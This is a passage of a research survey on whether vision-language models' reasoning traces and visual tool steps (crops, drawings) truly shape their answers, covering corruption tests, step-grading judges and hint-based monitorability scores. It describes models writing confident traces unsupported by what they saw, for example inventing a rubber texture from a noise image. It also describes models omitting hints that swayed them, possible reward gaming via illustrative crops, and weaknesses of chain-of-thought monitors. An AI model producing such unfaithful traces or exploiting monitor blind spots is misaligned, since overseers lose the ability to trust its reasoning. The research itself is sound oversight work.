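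A model's earlier reasoning text can strongly influence its later answers even when the model can see a new image clearly. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers swapped the input image partway through a reasoning trace and had the model process the new one from scratch. The more of the earlier reasoning the researchers kept, the worse the models did, and models trained to reason at length declined most.

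Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoid the leak by replacing each crop as soon as the model requests it. The model then writes everything that follows with the wrong crop in front of it. The replacement has the same shape as the real crop but comes from a random part of the photograph. These are the results on V*:

| Model | No crops | Real crops | Wrong crops | Wrong crops, with an answer forced |
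|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | not tested |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | not tested |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

Corrupting the crops again had little effect on DeepEyes, so the leak doesn't explain the earlier result for that model. Thyme's small change means little, because it requested a crop on only about one question in ten. The last three models were strongly affected. They often detected that the crop didn't show what they had requested and tried again. On many questions they reached the limit of 12 requests without giving an answer, which counted as wrong.

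The last column shows the results when Wang and colleagues made the models answer at that limit. The Qwen models recovered much of their lost accuracy but still did worse than with no crops at all. The wrong crops must therefore have not only withheld useful evidence but also confused the models or made them keep searching without success, and a drop in accuracy includes both kinds of harm. Accuracy varied by several points when the researchers repeated the experiment with new random crops, but the large drops remained.

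In one example, the question is whether a glove is made of rubber, cotton, kevlar or leather. DeepEyes guessed rubber, tried to zoom in to confirm this, and received an image of pure noise. It then wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of a flexible material that matched rubber, and described its smooth texture. Someone who read only this text would have no reason to suspect that the zoomed-in image was noise. By contrast, when Mini-o3 received a crop from the wrong place, it wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, then chose a new rectangle to crop.

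Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops before the model had written anything about them. They read off the probability of each option immediately after the crop arrived and calculated

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{most likely wrong option})$$

For example, if the model gives rubber a probability of 0.7 and leather 0.2, *g* is 0.5. They then compared *g* after the real crop with *g* after a random one, keeping the earlier text and the request identical. Nothing the model wrote after seeing the real crop could affect this comparison.

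For DeepEyes, *g* rose by 0.41 on average after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so most of the improvement came from making the request and receiving some image, whatever it showed. This agrees with the test in which Guo and colleagues replaced the output of DeepEyesV2's code with an empty placeholder. For Qwen3-VL-8B, *g* rose by 0.20 after a real crop and hardly at all after a random one, so the content of the crop mattered.

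Even then, the average combines two very different groups of requests. In 64% of them, Qwen3-VL-8B was already almost certain of the right answer (*g* above 0.95) before it requested the crop, and the crop made practically no difference. In the rest, the real crop raised *g* by 0.55 more than a random one did. A person reading the trace couldn't tell which crops made a difference.

Results also vary between tests. Wrong crops lowered Pixel-Reasoner's score by only 2 points on V*, but by 15 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, another set of detailed photographs. The small drop on V* therefore doesn't show that Pixel-Reasoner ignores its crops.

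### Rewarding useful crops

Liu and colleagues blame the reward used in training. Like DeepEyes's bonus for zooming, Pixel-Reasoner's "curiosity" reward doesn't depend on what the crop shows.

Their remedy is to pay only for crops that are sufficient and small. The score for an attempt is

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha \, r_s \, r_m$$

The first two terms work as they do in DeepEyes's reward. To set *r*ₛ, a second vision-language model receives the question and the crops, but not the full photograph. If it answers correctly, *r*ₛ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The term *r*ₘ compares the size of the crops with those in the model's other attempts at the same question:

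$$r_m = \frac{\text{average number of image tokens per attempt}}{\text{number of image tokens in this attempt}}$$

The researchers cap *r*ₘ at 2 and set α to 0.5. Suppose attempts at a question use 400 image tokens on average. A 200-token crop that clearly shows the glove earns 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. The whole photograph, at 1,600 tokens, also shows the glove but earns only 0.5 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125. A small crop of the pavement earns nothing.

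The size term turned out to be essential. Without it, the model learned to "crop" the entire photograph, usually twice.

Starting from the same model, Liu and colleagues compared several rewards. They then had GPT-4o try to answer the V* questions from the crops alone:

| Reward used in training | Questions GPT-4o could answer from the crops |
|---|---|
| Correct answer and format only | 28.8% |
| The same, plus the curiosity reward | 7.9% |
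| The same, plus sufficient and small crops | 75.9% |

The curiosity reward made the crops worse, which supports the diagnosis. But the crops were already poor when training included no bonus for cropping, so a badly designed bonus can't be the whole cause. Rewarding only the final answer seems to be enough to leave a model with uninformative crops.

GPT-4o could answer 59.4% of the questions using DeepEyes's crops and 41.0% using Pixel-Reasoner's. Human annotators reached similar figures and also scored the new model much higher. The new model answered 91.1% of the V* questions correctly, slightly more than DeepEyes, but did worse than DeepEyes on HR-Bench 4K (72.5% against 76.3%).

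A model that produces better crops doesn't necessarily rely on them. The reward depends on whether a different model could answer from the crop, so the first model could earn it by solving the problem from the full photograph and then cropping the right object as an illustration.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the new model's crops with noise, its accuracy on V* fell from 91.1% to 88.0%. They assess such changes with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed and calculates how often coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly. The reported p-value of 0.07 matches seven answers going from right to wrong and one going from wrong to right, since eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time.

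The effects on HR-Bench were even less certain, and accuracy at 4K rose by a point with noise. Planted mistakes in the text lowered the new model's accuracy by at least about 17 points on every test, a larger drop than for either of the other models. The training produced much better crops, but there is only weak evidence that it made the answers depend on them. Since the text was fixed in these tests too, some of the dependence may not have shown up.

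### See2Think

Crops don't change the content of a photograph. In July 2026, Yan and colleagues published See2Think, a broader test in which models could also have lines, labels and highlights drawn on an image. It has 1,200 problems, 100 in each of 12 categories. Half are two-dimensional, such as geometry, chemistry and pattern puzzles. Another 200 are about objects in three-dimensional scenes, and 400 are about real-world situations, such as a robot picking something up.

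To exclude problems that don't need an image, the researchers had one model describe the image in detail and another try to answer from the description. They discarded any problem the second model solved in at least three of five attempts. They also removed the answer options from most of the remaining problems, which makes guessing harder.

GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B each worked through all the problems in four settings:

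- **Words only:** the model reasons in writing about the original image.
- **Planned drawing:** it may also describe what it would like to draw, but nobody draws it.
- **Correct drawing:** an image editor carries out the request and returns the picture. The editor doesn't know the answer.
- **Corrupted drawing:** the editor alters something relevant to the problem while keeping the picture natural-looking. The model receives no warning.

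| Model | Words only | Planned drawing | Correct drawing | Corrupted drawing | Answers that differed between correct and corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 54.2% |

"Correct drawing" means only that the editor tried to follow the model's instructions. No setting was best for every model, and seeing the drawing generally helped little. GPT-5.5 scored more than five points lower with the drawing than with words alone. The prompt may partly explain this, because it required a drawing in the first step of every solution, even if the model would not otherwise have made one.

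Yan and colleagues distinguish between a picture that helps a model and one the model depends on. On the three-dimensional scenes, Gemini scored 77.5% both in words and with correct drawings, so the drawings didn't help on average. With corrupted drawings, its score fell to 64.5%, so drawings it didn't need could still lead it to wrong answers. A picture can therefore be worth checking even if it doesn't help the model.

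Nearly all of the loss came from the three-dimensional scenes, where corruption lowered the four models' average accuracy from 63.6% to 50.0%. The averages for two-dimensional and real-world problems fell by less than half a point. One possible reason is that many of the three-dimensional problems involve finding an object and then counting or comparing others relative to it, so a marker on the wrong object leads to errors in every later step. In one example, corrupted markers changed o3's count from two to five.

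### Judging whether a model used its drawing

Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read every trace with correct drawings, choose its most important visual step, and give that step three scores of 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Score | Question | Range of averages for the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Action relevance | Did the model ask for a useful drawing? | 0.96–0.99 |
| Render faithfulness | Did the editor draw what the model asked for? | 0.59–0.63 |
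| Feedback uptake | Did the later reasoning use what the drawing showed? | 0.69–0.87 |

The models' requests were nearly always sensible, but the editor often drew them badly. "Faithfulness" here refers to how closely the editor's drawing matches the request, not to the model's computation. Qwen had the highest score for feedback uptake but the lowest accuracy, so a model can use what a picture shows and still reason badly with it.

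To assess feedback uptake, GPT-5.4 looked for signs in the trace that the model had used the drawing, much as a person would, without changing anything. Yan and colleagues compared these judgments with the effect of corruption, and the two agreed well in the three-dimensional scenes. Corruption lowered scores by 3.5 points on problems where GPT-5.4 had found no uptake, 10.3 where it had found some and 15.5 where the uptake seemed clear.

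Elsewhere, the judgments were almost no help in predicting whether the answer depended on the drawing. On real-world problems where the trace clearly seemed to use its drawing, accuracy was 0.7 points *higher* with corrupted drawings, so a trace can discuss its drawing at length without the right answer depending on it.

Two people also reviewed the judge's work on 240 traces, chosen to include many failures. They found 93% to 97% of the judgments at least partly reasonable, depending on the score, but disagreed about how many were fully reasonable. For render faithfulness, one reviewer put that share at 83.8% and the other at 56.7%. The averages are probably good enough to show that drawing was a weak point, but not to separate models whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

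The researchers also audited the corrupted pictures, since an image editor may fail to introduce the intended error. Of 120 cases, only 68 (56.7%) passed all five criteria, which included whether the change was actually wrong and whether it could affect the answer. Accuracy on those 68 fell by 8.8 points, or six problems. When the researchers included cases that failed one criterion, the drop was only 3.2 points, or three problems out of 94. The full results may therefore understate how much a well-made false picture would mislead these models, although the audited sample is too small to say by how much.

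### Many changed answers, little change in accuracy

The most striking figures in See2Think are the shares of answers that changed, from 32.7% for Gemini to 54.2% for Qwen. It may seem odd that half of a model's answers could change while its accuracy falls by only a point or two. A hypothetical set of 100 problems shows how this can happen:

| Answer with the correct picture | Answer with the corrupted picture | Problems |
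|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 25 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 22 |

The model gets 45 problems right with the correct pictures and 43 with the corrupted ones, so accuracy falls by two points. Yet 40 answers change: 10 from right to wrong, 8 from wrong to right, and 22 from one wrong answer to another. The first two groups nearly cancel out, and the third doesn't affect accuracy.

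Liu and colleagues count the first two kinds of change in their revised paper, and they too found more such changes after altering the text than after altering the crops of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. In this example, their count would be 18, which still leaves out the 22 problems on which one wrong answer replaced another. Such changes could be common in See2Think, where models got more than half of the problems wrong and most questions weren't multiple choice. No model scored above 4% on the robot manipulation problems, so nearly every changed answer there was wrong both before and after.

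The corrupted pictures may not have caused all 40 changes in the example, because language models usually choose each token partly at random and can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. If a rerun with correct pictures changed 30 of the 100 answers, corruption would have added only about 10 changes. If the rerun changed only two, corruption would have added about 38, and the 40 changes would be strong evidence that the answers depend on the pictures.

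Yan and colleagues report no such rerun. Results from other tasks differ too much to supply the missing number:

- *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes pairs of identical runs that reached different yes-or-no conclusions 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the model.
- *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that only 0.7% to 2.7% of results ever changed on a set of tool-calling tasks, with the models set to always pick the most probable token. Rewording the prompt made much more difference.
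- *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that an AI judge comparing meanings changed its own verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with that setting. This matters because See2Think also relies on an AI judge to decide whether two answers differ.

One result in See2Think hints that answers vary considerably by chance. In three-dimensional scenes where the editor had followed the request perfectly, 8.5% of answers went from wrong to right when the model saw the drawing instead of only planning it, and 8.2% went from right to wrong. The drawings may have helped and harmed about equally often, but random variation would also produce nearly equal gains and losses.

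A proper baseline would repeat the whole procedure with correct pictures, including a new drawing from the editor, since the editor's output may vary too. Rerunning each problem several times would be better still, because researchers could then compare the spread of answers with correct pictures to the spread with corrupted ones, instead of comparing two single attempts.

The loss of accuracy in the three-dimensional scenes is much harder to explain as chance. Random variation should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it, but all four models did worse. For example, o3 fell from 135 to 96 correct answers out of 200. This loss is better evidence that the answers depend on the picture than the larger share of changed answers is.

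### Limits of replacing a picture

A model can still answer correctly when a picture is corrupted, because it falls back on the original image or recognizes that the replacement is wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.4% on V* with crops from the wrong place but 61.8% with blank ones. In one example, it apologized for a technical problem with the display, then answered from the full photograph. Testing with only blank crops would have made this model seem much less dependent on its crops than testing with plausible wrong ones did.

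Written reasoning has a similar problem. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, inserted sentences into traces in which models were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Sentences written by the researchers or copied from other traces had little effect on the decision. Sentences with similar meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point. The outside sentences often didn't fit the train of thought, and the model ignored or soon overwrote them.

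Models can also restore what a researcher removes. Macar and colleagues found that a deleted idea often came back later in the trace, so they kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed out. Mini-o3's second attempt to find the glove is a visual example of the same problem. A picture that the same model produced on another attempt at the problem might be a more natural replacement.

A picture can also matter in one task and not in another, so general statements about a model are risky. *Visual-OPSD* (2026), which studies models that generate their own pictures, reports that removing or corrupting these pictures left accuracy largely unchanged on nine benchmarks. But *SelfThinker* (2026) reports that the score of one such model, ThinkMorph-7B, fell from 45.9% to 39.7% on a visual search task without its picture.

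The amount of attention to a picture doesn't reliably show whether the answer depends on it. *Visual-OPSD* also finds that a generated picture dominates the model's attention whatever it shows. Before Yang and colleagues applied View Dropout, the panorama received 63.6% of the answer's attention to images under ordinary training, but blocking the panorama barely changed the score.

Even if corrupting a picture changes the answer, the model may not have used the correct picture to find its original answer. A shopkeeper who adds up a bill mentally and then checks it on a broken calculator might change a correct total, even though that total didn't come from the calculator. Gemini may have used its drawings as a check in this way, since it did equally well without them. If so, a drawing could lead the model to a wrong answer, but it wouldn't show a person checking the trace how the model found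 the answer.

A changed answer also doesn't show which feature of the picture mattered or how the model used it. If repainting a marker changes the model's count from two to five, the marker affected the answer. But the model could have counted the objects one by one or estimated the number at a glance, and the picture would look the same in both cases.

Finally, outsiders can run these tests only if they control the images a model receives. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not let them replace the intermediate images in o3's own tool use. Yan and colleagues got around this by supplying their own image editor and instructions, so their results for o3 and GPT-5.5 describe the models in that setup. The crops a customer sees in a commercial product could matter either more or less to the answer.

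## Grading the steps: right answers reached through wrong steps

Outsiders can grade a model's steps even when they can't replace its pictures. They need only the trace and something to compare it with, such as the original image or a known solution. Grading can show whether the image supports a step, or whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps, but not whether the answer depended on that step.

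*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical models, found that when one of these models made a claim about an image, 60.9% of the time its answer stayed the same whatever image it received. Some of those claims were presumably true, so a grader would have been right to pass them.

### Separating what a model sees from what it infers

Uppaal and colleagues use a second vision-language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the image and the trace, and begins by describing the image in its own words. It then labels each sentence of the trace as perception, if it describes the image, or reasoning, if it draws a conclusion. Only perception sentences get a grade:

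$$\text{ungrounded rate} = \frac{\text{perception sentences that misdescribe the image}}{\text{all perception sentences}}$$

In one example, a model has to identify which of two solutions contains more dissolved particles. It writes that A has five and B has four, so the answer is A. The counts are perception steps, and the conclusion is a reasoning step. One of the counts is wrong, but a miscount doesn't always change the answer. If B had three particles, for example, A would still have more.

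Two of the researchers graded 300 traces by hand to test the judges. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters always give the same numbers and close to 0 when their numbers are unrelated. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 0.93 for the number of perception sentences and 0.69 for the number of ungrounded ones. For ungrounded sentences on science questions, agreement was only 0.56. Asking the judge to justify its labels slightly reduced agreement.

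These figures overstate how closely the judge and people agree because they are based on totals for each trace. If the judge flags only the second sentence and a person flags only the third, that counts as perfect agreement. The judge may be good enough to compare models on average, but the study doesn't show that a reader can trust the judge's verdict on a particular sentence.

### Better steps, but not always better answers

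Uppaal and colleagues describe the link between grounded steps and correct answers as weak. Their results for four small models on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details, support this. The table also shows the effect of a repair procedure.

| Model | Ungrounded rate | After repair | Accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 2.3% | 50.7% | 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |
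| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 3.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

Before the repair, the most accurate of the four models had the most ungrounded steps, and the least accurate had the fewest. Anyone choosing among them by the quality of their steps would have picked the least accurate model, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

In the repair procedure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for the first ungrounded sentence in the trace. The original model rewrites that sentence, in up to three attempts, and continues from there. The procedure more than halved every model's ungrounded rate. Accuracy rose for three of the models and fell by three points for OpenVLThinker. ThinkLite-VL also gained 4.1 and 9.0 points on two other tests.

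Of the 5,532 sentences that Claude flagged, the models fixed 2,096 on the first attempt and 1,219 on the second or third. They never fixed the other 2,217 (40%).

The gains in accuracy may not come from better grounding. When the researchers replaced Claude with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ThinkLite-VL's ungrounded rate on MMVP fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but its accuracy dropped to 32.0%, lower than with no repair. If grounded steps were enough to improve the answers, both versions should have helped. Claude also has access to the image, so by rejecting sentences until it accepts one, it may pass information about the image to the weaker model.

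Another remedy is to reward good steps during training. *H-GRPO* (Peh, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has a model write each step as a small question, its answer and a box around the supporting part of the image. Training rewards steps that match a reference solution, in any order. This improved both the steps and the final answers, though a model could also earn the reward by learning to write steps that only look like a good solution.

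### Spot the difference

A judge's task is easier when the researchers already know what is in the image. For SPD-Faith Bench, Lv and colleagues edited photographs by recolouring, removing or moving objects, then had people check the results. Of the 3,000 pairs of pictures, 2,000 have one difference and 1,000 have two to five. The model has to compare the two pictures, so knowing what kitchens or streets usually contain is little help.

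Lv and colleagues describe two types of failure. In *perceptual blindness*, the model misses the difference and guesses. In *perception-reasoning dissociation*, it appears to look at the right place, but its reasoning contradicts what it saw. In one case, heatmaps of the model's attention highlight the food that differs between two pictures, while the model writes that the pictures are identical. The second type is harder to establish, because a model that looked at the right spot but failed to notice the change would produce the same heatmap and text.

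In one test, models answer two questions about each pair of pictures: "Are the two pictures the same?" and "Are the two pictures different?" A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. GPT-4o did this on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 16.5% and 37.5%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself less on hard pairs (12.2%) than on easy ones (23.0%), because it missed more differences, calling the pictures the same in 90.1% of hard cases and 76.0% of easy ones.

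For pairs with several differences, the model first gives a count. The researchers then tell it that the pair has that many differences and ask it to find them. GPT-4o compares each difference the model describes with the list of actual edits, and the score is the share that match. GLM-4.5V did best of the 12 models, with 58.3%, while GPT-4o scored 39.3%. Both scored much higher at detecting that the pictures differed at all, with 92.5% and 82.0% respectively.

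Lv and colleagues call this gap "Seeing but Lying", which goes too far. Every pair in this part of the test contains differences, so a model that always said "different" would get a perfect score for noticing them. The researchers also intended the follow-up question to encourage models to make things up. A model that guessed three differences and can find only two has to make one up or take back its first answer.

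The proposed remedy, SAGE, needs no training. While the model writes, SAGE increases its attention to the image and weakens parts of the network that may override visual information. It also favours words that become less likely when the relevant region is masked. Of the differences Qwen2.5-VL-7B described, 29.5% were real without SAGE and 33.7% with it, so about two thirds were still wrong.

### Steps that a program can check

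The artificial word problems that Puduppully and colleagues used need no judge, because the software that writes each problem also records which quantities depend on which. Their program checks that a trace

1. uses only quantities it has already defined,
2. calculates each quantity from exactly the right inputs,
3. gets the arithmetic right, and
4. ends with the quantity in the question.

Numbers wrap around at 23, so 21 + 18 is 16.

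In one problem, a quantity belonging to storks is seven more than the number of organs in each owl, but the model adds seven to the number of *cells* in each owl. Both numbers happen to be zero, so every later result, including the answer, is correct.

The model had trained only on valid traces of up to 15 operations. At that length, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid traces. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and, as mentioned earlier, 31.6% at 23. In 377 of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, the fault was a step with the wrong inputs. The researchers worked out how the right answer survived in each case:

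| What happened to the error | Traces |
|---|---|
| The wrong inputs gave the same value as the right ones | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value affected later steps, but the answer came out the same | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

A reader who checked only the sums would have missed all of these errors. The overall rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary arithmetic, because coincidences are common with only 23 possible values, and about 15% of the problems have zero as their answer. Another 352 of the 750 traces failed because the program could not parse them. A person might forgive the slip in one of these, which used a capital U after defining only a lowercase u.

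Even so, the program's check is stronger evidence than a model's verdict. The program has the complete solution, applies the same written rules every time and can't be swayed by fluent prose. Anyone can also list what it misses, which nobody can do for a judge that is itself a neural network. It checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them, so it passes a trace that multiplies the right numbers in the wrong pairs. At 20 operations, 132 traces passed with a wrong answer, 124 of them for this reason.

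The drawback is that the test is very narrow. The models were tiny, were given no images and were trained only on these problems. Photographs don't come with a complete list of what is true of them, so a program can't check most descriptions of photographs in this way.

The validity of a step also doesn't show why the model took it. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of some problems but changed the question. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of those steps led towards the answer to the *original* question. Each could be valid but irrelevant to the new question.

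### How well models grade visual steps

A model that scores individual steps is called a process reward model, because developers can use its scores as rewards in training. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *What, Whether and How?*, built ThinkWithImages-PRMBench to measure how well existing vision-language models score steps. They collected traces from DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and two other models that crop images, and people labelled every step in 1,206 of the traces. Of the 12,714 steps, 52.8% were correct, 41.2% were incorrect and the rest were neutral.

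The annotators sorted the errors into seven types. Four concern what the model saw or understood: a missed object, a wrong attribute, a wrong relationship or a misread question. A fifth is misuse of tools. The other two concern the link between the steps and the answer: the answer doesn't follow from the steps, or an early step already settles it and the rest are redundant. The annotators judged even these two by reading the trace, without changing a step to see what happened.

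People graded 81.2% of the steps correctly, but they were not casual readers, who may notice fewer faults. The best of the 12 models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, scored 52.4%, slightly below the 52.8% that a grader would get by approving every step. The model seems to have done almost exactly that, since it detected less than 4% of the errors of each type.

GPT-4o detected 79.3% of the answers that didn't follow from their steps, but only 4.6% of the tool-use errors. That is a serious weakness in a grader of visual steps, because the tools produce the pictures. Most models were also less accurate on steps that extracted part of an image than on text steps.

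A separate analysis in the same paper found that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 78.9% of correct steps but caught only 38.8% of incorrect ones. These rates imply an overall accuracy of at least 57%, but the main results report 36.8%, so the exact figures are doubtful. The tendency to approve incorrect steps is clearer because it appears in both sets of results.

Weak graders can still be somewhat useful. Zhou and colleagues had models propose eight versions of each next step and let a grader choose the best. Accuracy generally rose by 1% to 8%, though Pixel-Reasoner hardly improved.

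These graders date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also miss many errors. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, planted errors in generated pictures and in good answers about images, for example by changing a dalmatian to a labrador in an answer. People confirmed that each error deserved a lower score. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 then graded the results, and in some settings they left more than half of the errors unpenalized. They did worse on pictures than on text. Sometimes a grader named the error in its comments but left the score unchanged, and letting it reason more didn't reliably help.

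The graders did better when they saw the good and bad versions side by side, which may be why choosing among eight candidates works at all. Someone checking a single trace has no good version to compare it with.

A correct final answer doesn't make the errors easier to find. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, using 738 pairs of traces that reach the same correct answer. One trace in each pair contains a planted visual, logical or clerical error. They report that small judge models are poor at detecting reasoning errors, and that weaknesses persist in larger commercial models. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that judges are also biased towards answers that give more information, and that they pay little attention to the image. Such a judge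 might rate highly the detailed account of a rubber glove that DeepEyes produced from visual noise.

### Judges with the same blind spots

A model that misreads an image has trouble catching its own mistake. When ThinkLite-VL had to find its own ungrounded sentences, its ungrounded rate on MMVP fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%, whereas it fell to 1.7% when Claude found them. Similarly, Lv and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B revised its own work, the share of its described differences that were real fell slightly, from 29.5% to 27.7%.

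A different model may share some of the same weaknesses, especially if it comes from the same developer. In the repair experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet selected which sentences to rewrite and Claude 4 Sonnet graded the outcome. They agreed almost perfectly on which steps were ungrounded, with an F1 score of 97.8 out of 100 (F1 combines missed errors and false alarms). Even so, both models could miss the same kind of error, in which case the repair would leave it in place and the grade wouldn't reveal it. The result with Qwen reduces this concern somewhat, because a detector from another company produced nearly the same improvement in Claude's grades.

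The judge and the models being graded overlap in other work too. GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the models tested in SPD-Faith Bench, though it didn't come first, and Yan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score how GPT-5.5 and other models used their drawings. Having the judge describe the image first, as Uppaal and colleagues do, can't fully solve the problem, because the judge's description may contain the same mistake as the trace, and the two will then match.

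Using several judges helps only with errors that at least one of them notices. In *C2-Faith* (2026), three models looked for planted errors in written reasoning. All three caught 79.8% of them. GPT-4.1 missed 40 errors that the other two found, and o4-mini missed four that the other two found. A panel of all three could catch those 44.

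## Planted cues and early answers: whether the trace reports what decided the answer

A trace can leave out whatever decided the answer even if every step in it is true. Graders can't mark down an omission they don't know about, so some researchers supply a known influence by adding a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is wrong. They select the cases in which the model switches to B and check whether the trace mentions the professor.

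Turpin, Michael and colleagues used planted cues in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was the first option. Cues like this changed models' answers without appearing in their traces. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that models trained to reason at length also often left hints out of their traces. Rewarding correct answers made the traces mention hints more often at first, but the improvement stopped with further training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study in which reasoning models acknowledged hints far more often than other models did, though that study tested only hints that appeal to a user's opinion.

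Training a model to write shorter traces can make it stop mentioning a hint that it followed. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* gives a medical question whose correct answer is dantrolene, with an added sentence claiming that doctors most often chose cyproheptadine. Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine and named the hint as its reason. A version trained to write very short traces also chose cyproheptadine but gave only clinical reasons. Among responses that followed such hints, an AI monitor judged that the short-trace version had ignored the hint in 40%, compared with 6% for the original. Hints about a user's political or other preferences remained about as easy to detect, even in traces up to 70% shorter.

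These results apply to people who can read the trace. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that monitors do much worse at detecting an influence when they see only the reply to the user.

### Scoring the monitor

Some models would have given the hinted answer without the hint, and a monitor shouldn't have to flag those cases. Guan, Wang and colleagues allow for this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), whose score later studies have adopted. Let *X* be 1 if the question includes the hint, *Y* be 1 if the model gives the hinted answer, and *Z* be 1 if the monitor decides from the trace that the hint influenced the answer. The effect of the hint, and the smallest share of hinted answers it can account for, are

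$$TE = P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}0), \qquad R = \frac{TE}{P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1)}$$

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in eight of ten runs with the hint and two of ten without it. Then *TE* is 0.6 and *R* is 0.75, so the hint accounts for at least six of the eight answers. The monitor's detection rate is

$$D = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(Z{=}1 \mid X{=}1, Y{=}1)}{R}\right)$$

If it flags three of the eight, *D* is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. The full score also includes two rates for avoiding false alarms, one for runs without the hint and one for runs in which the model resisted it:

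$$g\text{-mean}^2 = D\,\sqrt{P(Z{=}0 \mid X{=}0)\;P(Z{=}0 \mid X{=}1, Y{=}0)}$$

This monitor scores 0.5 if it raises no false alarms. If it also flags one of the two runs in which the model did not follow the hint, its score falls to about 0.35. A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores zero.

The score doesn't measure whether the monitor flagged the right runs. In the example, flagging any six of the eight earns full marks, even if two of those six would have ended in the same answer without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes a similar point, that the metric uses observed answers although it is meant to measure what the hint caused.

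*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) applies the score to images and gives 0.25 as the score for random guessing. That is right only if the hint caused every hinted answer. Tossing a coin would score 0.33 in the example above, and 0.5 if the hint caused half of the hinted answers. A middling score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strong the hint was.

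### Cues in the text and in the image

Models mention some cues much more readily than others. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked vision-language models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, with a red box around one and a blue box around the other. They planted cues in the text, such as a suggested answer or asterisks around an option, and in the image, such as a suggestion written on the photograph or a thicker box around one object.

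The researchers had GPT-4.1 read the traces in which a cue had changed the answer. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned the text hints most often, but almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right. Other models hardly mentioned any of the cues. This is worrying for visual steps, which are often boxes drawn on an image, because a box might sway the answer through a feature that the model wouldn't mention and a person looking at the picture wouldn't pick out.

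Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models acknowledge only influences that seem reasonable. When classifying birds as water or land birds, models wrote that they had used the background. When judging whether a person in a photograph had blond hair, many models mentioned the person's gender, but none acknowledged using it to decide.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues set text directly against an image. They used geometry problems from MathVerse in a version that puts the whole problem in the picture, so a model that follows a written hint is giving it priority over the image. They selected problems that a model solved in more than half of ten runs without a hint, then added one of four:

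- A Stanford professor has indicated the answer.
- The user thinks it is the answer and asks for the model's view.
- A debugging message shows the option as a "reward estimate".
- The model has bribed a staff member for the solution and may decide whether to use it.

The professor had more influence than the user, and the debugging message had the least. Two of the four models tested were instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-VL), meaning they were trained to follow requests but not specifically to reason at length. The other two were trained to reason (Qwen3-VL-Thinking).

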